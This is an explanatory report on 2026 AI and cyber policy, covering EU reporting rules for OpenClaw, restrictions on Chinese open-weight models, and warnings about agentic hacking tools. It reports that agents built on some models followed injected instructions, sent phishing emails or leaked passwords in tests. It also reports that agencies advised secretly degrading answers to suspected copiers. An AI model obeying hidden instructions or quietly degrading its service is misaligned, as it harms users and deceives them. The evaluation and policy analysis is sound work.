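The Act treats people differently according to their role because much of the world's free software has no company behind it, and a volunteer could hardly promise to file a report within 24 hours.

| Role | Example | Duty to report exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor to somebody else's project | A student who corrects a bug in OpenClaw | None |
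| Developer who publishes free software without earning money from it | A hobbyist with a fork of OpenClaw | None |
| Open-source software steward | A foundation that supports a project businesses use | From 11 December 2027 |
| Manufacturer | A company that sells a device with free software inside | Since 11 September 2026 |

The second and fourth roles differ in whether the developer monetises the software. Free software that its developer does not monetise is outside the Act, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. But a developer who gives a program away may still count as a manufacturer if they use it to sell other services or require users' personal data for purposes beyond security or interoperability.

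A developer does not become a manufacturer under the Act when someone else makes money from the code. OSADL (2026), an association of companies that use open-source software in industry, quotes a passage of the Act under which a free component counts as on the market only if its original maker monetises it. The volunteers who develop a component like Log4j therefore have no duty to report as manufacturers, but a company that sells a product containing it does.

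OSADL's *What are "Open Source Stewards" in the scope of the CRA?* explains that a steward, a new legal category, is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to specific free software intended for commercial activities and ensures its viability. An individual cannot be a steward, however important to the project. The European Commission describes the rules for stewards as "light-touch". From December 2027, stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with market surveillance authorities, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

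Stewards also have a narrower duty to report than manufacturers do. According to the text of Article 24 on Springlex, a steward must report an exploited flaw only to the extent that the steward takes part in developing the software, and a severe incident only if it affects systems that the steward provides for the development work. For example, a foundation would have to report a break-in on the server where it builds its releases, but not one at a company that merely uses the software.

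NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) does not distinguish between these roles. It states that "all entities" must now report, but the duty does not apply to stewards for more than another year, and hobbyists have no duty to report.

The Commission published guidance on the Act, including a part on free software, on 27 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Industry critics say the Commission has still not made clear that organisations which support a project only incidentally are exempt from being stewards, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance*. A company might hesitate to lend a project two engineers for a few months if it thought this could bring legal duties.

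### Who answers for OpenClaw

For its first few months, OpenClaw was Peter Steinberger's personal project, and an individual cannot be a steward. On 15 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*).

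OpenClaw announced that foundation in mid-2026 as a non-profit under American law, with a full-time staff, to keep the program open, independent and under the permissive MIT licence. The foundation is the legal maintainer, but Steinberger still makes the decisions, "especially the technical ones", and has the most influence over the code. He works for OpenAI, a major donor that sells AI models, and leads its team working on improvements to OpenClaw.

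The OpenClaw Foundation is probably a steward under the EU Act, because it is a legal person that pays people to maintain a program, and businesses build products on that program. It is funded by donations and has announced no plan to charge for OpenClaw. If it later sold a version with paid support, it could become the manufacturer of that version and remain the steward of the free one. The compliance company Sorena bases this possibility on the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026.

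The Act also applies to organisations outside the EU, so being American does not exempt the foundation. But the foundation may have trouble determining which national team to report to. With no office, representative, importer or distributor in the EU, it would have to report to the team in the country with the most users. That country is hard to identify because internet scans locate servers rather than users.

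The foundation has no duty to report to the EU until 11 December 2027, even if attackers are using a flaw in OpenClaw today, but a company that sells a product based on OpenClaw in the EU already has a duty to report. Suppose a firm in Lyon sells a small computer with OpenClaw installed. If attackers break into a customer's machine through a flaw in OpenClaw's Gateway, the firm must warn the French team within 24 hours, although it did not write the faulty code. It may also have to wait for the foundation to fix the flaw.

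If the firm instead ran OpenClaw on its own servers and customers used it only through a browser, the service would not be a product under the Act. The firm would not have to report the same flaw under the Act, even if it exposed customers' keys.

Larger companies also build on OpenClaw. Microsoft has announced Scout, an agent for businesses based on OpenClaw's code, and the chip maker NVIDIA offers NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's own open models. Microsoft would be the manufacturer of any part of Scout that it sells in the EU for customers to run on their own machines. It is less clear whether NVIDIA would be the manufacturer of NemoClaw, which might count as monetised if NVIDIA uses it to sell other services. So until the end of 2027, European agencies will learn of attacks on OpenClaw mainly through companies that sell it in some form, since nobody is required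 to report on behalf of people who installed it themselves.

### A store of unpatched flaws

A government that collects reports of unfixed software flaws learns ways to break into computers. The guide cyberresilienceact.eu warns that leaked reports would become a "shopping list for attackers". The government could also be tempted to exploit the flaws itself.

The second worry is strongest for China. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued that the Chinese state controls several hacker groups and could use the reports for attacks immediately, according to B2B Cyber Security. Its experts assumed that China's steady supply of unknown flaws came from the ministry's database. Log4Shell does not support that assumption, since the ministry heard about it too late. But the state does have an opportunity, because a supplier has to report within two days, often long before it can finish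 a patch, and the report may describe a flaw that no attacker has found.

European reports are less useful to a spy or thief because they concern flaws that at least one attacker already knows, but they still have some value. An attack that one group uses quietly against a few targets could do far more damage if ten other groups learned of it, and a report about a widely sold product may go to response teams in all 27 EU countries.

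The main safeguard is that the first team may delay passing a report on. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when. The risk of sharing must outweigh the benefit, and a restrictive label such as those of the Traffic Light Protocol must be insufficient to control it. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

- The manufacturer expects to have a fix or other effective remedy within 72 hours. If it misses that date, the team must share the report.
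- The report contains enough detail for someone to build an attack from it. The team must share it once a remedy is available.
- The team can give the others enough information to protect their countries without the full report.
- The team is already acting as a go-between for a researcher and the manufacturer, who have yet to agree to disclosure.

The second condition is particularly relevant to open-source software. The Commission gives the example of a vulnerable version that differs only slightly from an earlier, safe one, so comparing the two reveals the mistake. Anyone can make that comparison for OpenClaw because every change to its code is public. A report that names the faulty version and the affected part of the program could be enough for a skilled attacker to find the flaw.

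A team may also withhold a report from a particular country if that country's team has recently had a break-in, or if there is good reason to believe that it cannot keep the report confidential, for example because it relies on outdated software. This is sensible but awkward, since the team would have to tell a partner that it considers that partner unsafe. If attackers compromise the platform itself, teams may stop sharing through it until ENISA restores its security.

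ENISA normally sees the full report, but a manufacturer can invoke special security grounds to limit what ENISA sees of the 72-hour notification. ENISA then learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the attack and that the manufacturer has invoked these grounds. If this information suggests a risk to the whole EU market, ENISA must recommend that the team release the full report, according to Springlex's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform*.

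These safeguards protect against leaks much better than against use by intelligence agencies. In some countries the response team belongs to a signals intelligence agency, and none of the grounds for delay explicitly covers a team that might pass a report to its own country's spies. Another team that suspected this could perhaps argue that such a team fails to keep reports confidential. The short early warning is probably a better protection, because a product name and a title are of little use for building an attack.

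### One flaw under both laws

A hypothetical case shows how the two laws interact. A company in Shenzhen sells a desktop assistant based on OpenClaw in China, Germany and France. It has no EU office, but its authorised representative is in Germany. One Monday, its engineers find a flaw in the code that the assistant shares with OpenClaw.

| Time | Event | Who learns of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Engineers find the flaw. The Chinese two-day limit starts. | The company |
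| Monday, 15:00 | The company tells the OpenClaw Foundation, as the Chinese rules allow. | The foundation |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | The report to the Chinese industry ministry is due. | The ministry |
| Thursday, 17:00 | The company confirms that attackers used the flaw against a customer in Munich. The EU clock starts. | Nobody new |
| Friday, 17:00 | The EU early warning is due. | Germany's response team and ENISA, then France's team |
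| Saturday, 12:00 | The foundation and the company publish fixes. | Everyone |
| Sunday, 17:00 | The EU notification is due. | Nobody new |
| Saturday two weeks later, 12:00 | The EU final report is due. | Nobody new |

If the company files each report at its deadline, the Chinese ministry learns of the flaw 56 hours before any European agency. Without the attack in Munich, the European agencies would have learned of it on Saturday, at the same time as everyone else. The foundation does not have to report anything, because its own EU reporting duty has not begun.

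Friday's deadline is difficult for the company because the flaw is still secret, and the Chinese rules forbid sharing it with foreign entities other than the product's supplier. That ban covers Germany's response team. The company could send only the minimum, with a vague title, and argue that this discloses no flaw. By Sunday the fix is public, and the company can describe the flaw freely.

If the foundation needed two more weeks for the fix, the company could no longer avoid the conflict that way. On Sunday it would have to describe the general nature of an unpublished flaw to the German team. The grounds for delay would not help, since they affect only what the German team passes on. The company would have to get the Chinese ministry's consent, if the ministry can give it, or break one of the two laws.

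Parts of this case are close to reality. Tencent sells agents in China and pays full-time maintainers to work on OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw, Tencent also has a "direct vulnerability-sync line" between the project and its security team. If that line carries reports in both directions, a flaw that an American researcher privately reports to the foundation may also reach Tencent. If one of Tencent's products has the same flaw, Tencent would then have two days to report it to the ministry. The foundation could prevent this by withholding the details from its commercial partners until a fix is ready, but Tencent's customers would then get their patch later.

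## Government restrictions on Chinese open-weight models and the evidence behind them

The reach of Chinese law over Chinese companies is also a main reason other governments restrict AI models from China. The first big case was DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. Within weeks, governments on several continents had limited the use of DeepSeek. Most restricted the app and the online service, which send data to China, but not the downloadable weights.

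### What the 2025 bans covered

Suppose a tax official pastes a taxpayer's letter into the DeepSeek app to get a summary. The letter goes to a server in China, where the authorities can demand it from the company. If the tax office instead downloads the model's weights and runs them on its own server, the letter stays on that server. The office could also rent a copy of the model from an American cloud company, and that company, rather than DeepSeek, would receive the letter.

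Blocking DeepSeek's website does not address the risks in the model's weights, which are present wherever the model runs. The model may repeat Chinese government positions, or obey instructions hidden in a document it reads more readily than another model would. Its developers could also have trained it to misbehave when it sees a particular phrase.

| Who acted, and when in 2025 | Whom the measure covered | App or online service | Downloaded weights |
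|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority, 30 January | Everyone in Italy | Both | No |
| Australia's Home Affairs department, 4 February | Federal government bodies | Both | Possibly, as a DeepSeek "product" |
| New York, 10 February | State devices and networks | App | Not mentioned |
| Virginia, 11 February | State agencies' employees and contractors | App | Not mentioned |
| South Korea's privacy regulator, 15 February | New users | New downloads of the app | No |
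| US Commerce Department, March | Its own staff | Both | Not mentioned |
| US Congress, late 2025 | Intelligence agencies' national security systems | Both | Not mentioned |

Italy and South Korea acted to protect the public's personal data, so they had no reason to restrict weights that send no data to DeepSeek. The American measures protected government systems. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) lists Virginia as the third state to act, after Texas and New York. The Commerce Department warned staff against using "applications, websites, or desktop apps", according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek ban*. The intelligence agencies' ban covers the "application, or any successor application or service", according to the policy database ETO AGORA.

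Many federal agencies blocked DeepSeek's service on their networks. The Agriculture Department did so on 28 January 2025 and had recorded one attempt to use it by the time FedScoop published *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*. The Transportation Department at first had trouble finding all the web addresses to block. Neither block would have stopped an employee from using an American company's product built on DeepSeek's weights.

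### The American order of 2026

In an order dated 24 July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have. The order also applies to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. This covers, for example, an American firm's help-desk software that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model in Virginia, even if no data leaves the state.

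The stated reasons mostly concern the online service. They include DeepSeek's servers in China, the Chinese government's access to company data, and the collection of users' personal details. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but the evidence it cited was research on flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Such flaws are weak evidence about the model weights. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* pointed out that some of the privacy worries could apply equally to American models.

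Agencies can ask for an exception 60 days in advance if they have a "compelling justification". The order does not cover national security systems, which fall under separate authorities. It became public only on 19 October, almost three months after its date, so other governments could not learn from it until then. China had handled its notices about OpenClaw similarly.

China's commerce ministry called the restrictions discriminatory and demanded their withdrawal, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). In *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, published by the Chinese state-run Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua argued that Washington can keep the models out of federal agencies but cannot contain their wider use, because anyone can deploy them independently. He is right, but DHS's stated aim was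 only to protect the agencies.

### Six companies accused of copying

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory that accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. The technique is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies often distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. The agencies objected to doing this with a competitor's model, against its terms of use and through disguised accounts. Based on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), such a campaign works roughly like this:

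1. The company buys premium subscriptions in bulk, or goes through "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from.
2. Its software sends the American model thousands or even millions of questions on a topic, and may ask it to write out its reasoning step by step.
3. The company trains its own model on the answers.
4. If the American provider blocks one route, the software switches to another.

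| Company | American models it allegedly copied from | Its own model or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others | Kimi K3 and K2 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Qwen, for customer service and agents |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Step 4, for coding and agents |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

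The agencies' accusations are unusually detailed, but some need careful reading. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after both first came out, so its answers can only have helped with later versions. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data, though according to SecureWorld they did not offer an independent figure.

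They were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stressed that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state coordination in the advisory.

China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and distillation "a common practice" that American companies use too. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). In its reply, the ministry did not address the fake accounts and disguised requests, the main part of the accusation. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

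This advisory is of little use to people who run the models. The OpenClaw warnings told users to close a port or install an update, but this one mainly tells American AI companies how to detect copying. A hospital in Nairobi that uses Kimi K3 could learn where some of the model's abilities may have come from, but not whether the model is safe to use.

The agencies advised AI companies to give suspected copiers subtly worse answers without telling them, which could still affect users abroad. A foreign start-up that sends many requests through a reseller might look like a copier and never find out why its answers got worse. But the agencies said companies should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, which matters to any government that tests American models through an ordinary account.

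Only American agencies signed, but they called for a response that includes "allied nations", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The State Department had already told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*.

### American companies that use Chinese models

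American firms use the same models widely. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security) and John Moolenaar (the Select Committee on China), published the results of a seven-month investigation of three companies:

- Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. It had said earlier that most of its AI work ran on American models, and that it used the Chinese ones only through approved American providers.
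- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when a company rents them online. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models. In August, 60% of its American requests, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and its records leave out companies that run the weights on their own servers.

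The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want public computing power for American open-weight models. The contract rule could affect companies outside the United States. For example, a German software company with an American federal contract might have to replace a Chinese model.

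Uren supports the plan for American open-weight models but finds the chairmen "a bit handwavy" on security. They warned that ordinary tests might miss dangers in Chinese models, but he thinks this is true of any AI system. DoorDash already treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the files, and accepts only secure file formats. These precautions protect against many of the risks in the weights, whichever country the model comes from.

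Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Its new owner, SpaceX, also develops the Grok models and so has a commercial reason to replace Kimi. China's embassy in London had already rejected similar American criticism as baseless and malicious, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. The same article quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warning that an outright American ban on freely available models could conflict with constitutional protection of speech. Chan preferred publishing findings about security risks and setting purchasing rules.

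### What the American government's tests found

Most of the published findings come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested one of the Kimi models.

| Published | Chinese model | Compared with | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4 | Behind on almost every test, and much easier to hijack |
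| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind, but cheap for its ability |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with mixed safeguards |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 and leading American models | Better than GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks, well behind the best American models |

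The first evaluation covered 19 benchmarks and included prompt injections. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the injected instructions. In simulations, some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

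NIST presented these results in a way that invited distrust abroad. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) also included the "adversary" label. The test results may be sound, but foreign officials could reasonably wonder whether NIST would have published the opposite finding.

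CAISI's later evaluations are better evidence of its independence because some results favour the Chinese models. In 2025, it reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI compares models across many tests using a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). It then finds the values that best fit the results and converts them to a scale on which a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. This 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds of success, so if V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should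 solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models, according to Lawfare, while CAISI estimated eight months. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on public mathematics problems, but scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of moving programs from one programming language to another. Because PortBench is unpublished, developers cannot train on it, which makes its results more convincing, but outsiders cannot check it either. CAISI did commit to its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

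CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, could be hijacked by attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. A government that bans Chinese models because DeepSeek's were easy to hijack in 2025 would be relying on outdated evidence for at least one of them.

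GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused to build working attacks in a set of ten agent tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. The same is true of American open-weight models such as gpt-oss, so this is a better argument for caution about all open-weight models than for a ban on Chinese ones.

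The tests give little support to the main reason for the DHS order. CAISI ran V4 and GLM-5.2 on servers under its own control, so the results don't show what DeepSeek's app sends to China. Neither evaluation included a search for malware or hidden triggers in the weights.

The British and American institutes published their joint results for Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. In one test, a model has to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cautions that the network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in. The institutes had also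 switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

This was useful timing, since Moonshot could still have delayed the release or changed the model.

### The joint test of AI agents

A larger group of governments also tests AI together, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In San Diego in December 2025, the members confirmed the new name and a narrower focus on measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and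 evaluation science*. The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions for evaluating AI.

Its third joint exercise was about AI agents, and all the founders except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. The participants first published results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

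To test for fraud and leaks, the teams gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but contained a trap. For instance, a user asks the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of them contains a password. A safe agent leaves that tweet out or asks first. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

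Model A, a large closed model, passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed 14% to 35% and averaged 23%. Overall pass rates were slightly higher in English, but only because of Model A. The researchers found no consistent pattern across languages, and with one run per language, small differences could be due to chance.

An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools, so these low rates do not mean that the agents behaved dangerously more than half the time. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. Model B was smaller as well as open-weight, so the results do not show that open-weight models are less safe. South Korea's institute tested several open-weight models and found that larger ones usually passed more often.

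The teams also had two other models judge the agents' behaviour. One disagreed with the human judges in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans. A Kenyan ministry that relied on an automatic judge could therefore get much less reliable results than a British ministry would.

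Human evaluators also disagreed. One might see harm in sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, while another would consider it normal. Some forced every case into pass or fail, while others more readily marked a difficult case as impossible to judge.

In the cyber exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, E and F, on 119 hacking puzzles from two collections, with ten attempts at each puzzle, and then varied the settings. The choice of collection affected success most, while rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Making the answers more random lowered Model E's success but not Model F's. For 57% of the puzzles in the easier collection, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so two laboratories that each ran the same one of these puzzles once could report opposite results.

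### Shared tests between rivals

Open-weight models suit shared testing because every government can download the same file and repeat the same test. This is harder with closed models. CAISI tested versions of American models with some safeguards switched off, and a ministry in Brazil or Vietnam has no right to the same access. If the ministry doubts the American results for GLM-5.2, however, it can rent powerful servers and run the public tests itself.

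The joint exercise shows that testers running such a check have to agree in advance on what counts as a failure, use the same settings and run each task several times. The uncertainty in the cyber results fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so even a small institute could repeat each task enough times. It would also need native speakers to check the AI judges.

Undecided governments could find the network more credible than CAISI alone, because members such as Kenya and Singapore have less at stake in the rivalry between American and Chinese companies. But the network withheld the names of the models it tested in the agent exercise. This kept attention on methods and probably made it easier for everyone to take part, but governments cannot use the results to decide whether to allow Kimi K3 on their computers. The joint British and American test named its model, and a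 similar test with Singapore or Kenya as a partner would help undecided governments more.

Involving China would be much harder. CAISI would have to share its unpublished tests, and if they reached Chinese developers, the scores would become worthless. Detailed tests of hacking ability could also help attackers. U.S. agencies would also have trouble explaining joint testing with China when their government calls Chinese models "adversary AI." As a modest start, each side could run the same public test on the same open-weight model and publish its settings.

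American and Chinese testers could agree on how often an agent obeys hidden instructions and still disagree on the main question about DeepSeek's online service, which is whether Chinese law makes it unsafe for American officials. Shared tests would help most with the model weights, where the questions are more technical.

The weights may also become harder to obtain. In October 2026, Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. If the restrictions cover downloads, foreign governments could still test the older models they already have but would need permission to test the newest ones.

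## Warnings about openly published AI attack tools

An agentic offensive framework is a program that uses language models to automate stages of an attack on a computer network, such as finding weak points, getting in and copying data. CISA uses the term for ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI, among others. Developers published several of these as open-source software for penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its systems to find weaknesses before criminals do.

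ARTEX, the best known of these tools, relies on a language model from an outside provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX uses the model to plan the work and direct several agents. A bank's security team and a thief can use identical copies, but only the security team has the network owner's permission to attack.

By September 2025, criminals were using the AI tool HexStrike, which the researcher Muhammad Osama had built for defenders, to attack newly disclosed flaws in Citrix equipment, according to the consultancy Ankura (2025). ARTEX, another such tool, appeared on GitHub on 26 July 2026 and won a contest run by the Chinese company Baidu on 3 September, ahead of about 150 teams, according to Realtid's *AI-attacker mot finansbolag och banker*, a Swedish report. On 27 September, three days after the last public version came out,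 someone began using it against South Korean banks.

The attacker avoided the banks' well-guarded websites. They got into Shinhan Bank, which lost 25,727 records, through a service that loan brokers use to track applications, and into KB Kookmin Bank through a mobile system for staff. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had also used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and had left the session records on servers that anyone could open. In those sessions, the attacker asked where stolen Korean data is usually sold and requested a CV listing the results of the attacks.

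### What the FBI and CISA disclosed

The FBI published its warning about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reported that the agency had seen campaigns worldwide since at least August, against targets including banks, governments, hospitals, chip makers and law firms. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours.

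The FBI gave two examples. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. In the other, attackers used a compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service to try to get into its customers' systems. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of them, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) pointed out that the number counts attempted sign-ins. The security company Huntress found that attackers had compromised at least 162 customer environments, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

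The FBI did not blame any government or give a total number of victims, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026). Microsoft, however, attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, and reported that North Korean state hackers were also using ARTEX, according to Markovic's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

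According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026), the FBI advised organisations to list all their internet-facing systems, including forgotten ones, restrict access to cloud administration pages, and limit how many requests anyone can send to sensitive interfaces. The list is probably the most useful measure, because ARTEX is particularly good at finding systems that get little attention, like the brokers' service at Shinhan. The FBI marked the notice TLP:CLEAR, so foreign agencies and newspapers could repeat all of it.

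CISA's alert of 30 November covered the whole class of tools. According to MeriTalk, the agency had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, but did not say how many or name the federal agencies. CISA's main point was that the tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations at once, but do not change their techniques or the flaws they exploit.

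CISA's advice was therefore familiar. It told organisations to take systems off the internet where possible, adopt logins that resist phishing, store logs where an intruder cannot alter them, and decide who may cut off a compromised system. For patching, it referred them to BOD 26-04, its directive that sets a three-day deadline for fixing the most urgent flaws. That deadline can still help against a three-hour intrusion, because the three hours begin when an attacker picks a target, and an organisation that fixed the flaw a week earlier has already closed that way in.

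Detection is harder to adapt to the new speed of attacks. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infecting a machine, so a team that reads its alerts every morning will usually be too late.

On 1 December the FBI's director, Kash Patel, followed up with Countershift, a six-step approach to preparing for, responding to and reporting intrusions. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) collected reactions from the security industry. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security approved of the government acting as a "weather station". Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos thought the warnings came late, and wanted the FBI to alert a fourth company when it sees the same attack at three others. He also asked for shared round-the-clock monitoring, since whoever gets an alert at a small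 water utility at 2 a.m. may not know what they can safely disconnect.

### Earlier and parallel warnings in Asia

India's response team, CERT-In, warned the public four weeks before the FBI did. Its advisory of 15 October described a financially motivated campaign that used open-source attack agents and had cut the time between break-in and damage from days to a few hours. The advisory called the weaknesses that the agents exploited "conventional", much as CISA did six weeks later.

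| Date in 2026 | Issuer | Intended for | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | CERT-In | Financial companies | The campaign against them |
| 15 October | CERT-In | The public | Misuse of open-source attack agents, and test agents that strayed into Indian systems |
| 3 November | CERT-In and India's cybercrime centre | Financial companies | Theft through payment systems |
| 4 November | CERT-In's financial team | Financial companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | ARTEX, PentAGI, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI |
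| 13 November | FBI | The public | ARTEX |
| 13 November | CSA, Singapore | All organisations in Singapore | A rise in attacks, partly sped up by AI |
| 30 November | CISA | The public, especially US organisations | The four tools India had named, and HexStrike |
| 1 December | FBI | Mainly US organisations | Countershift |

India issued its warnings while the thefts were under way. Two lenders in Mumbai lost about $2 million through more than 700 unauthorised transfers on 8 and 9 October, according to Mint's *CERT-In flags China-Linked AI cyberattacks on Indian banks*. Mint's *How AI-driven cyberattacks are targeting India's financial sector* reported that an advisory issued on 4 November updated one from 9 October. By then, attackers had returned to some companies that had acted on restricted notices but had not fixed everything. They sometimes attacked on weekends and holidays, when fewer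 people were watching.

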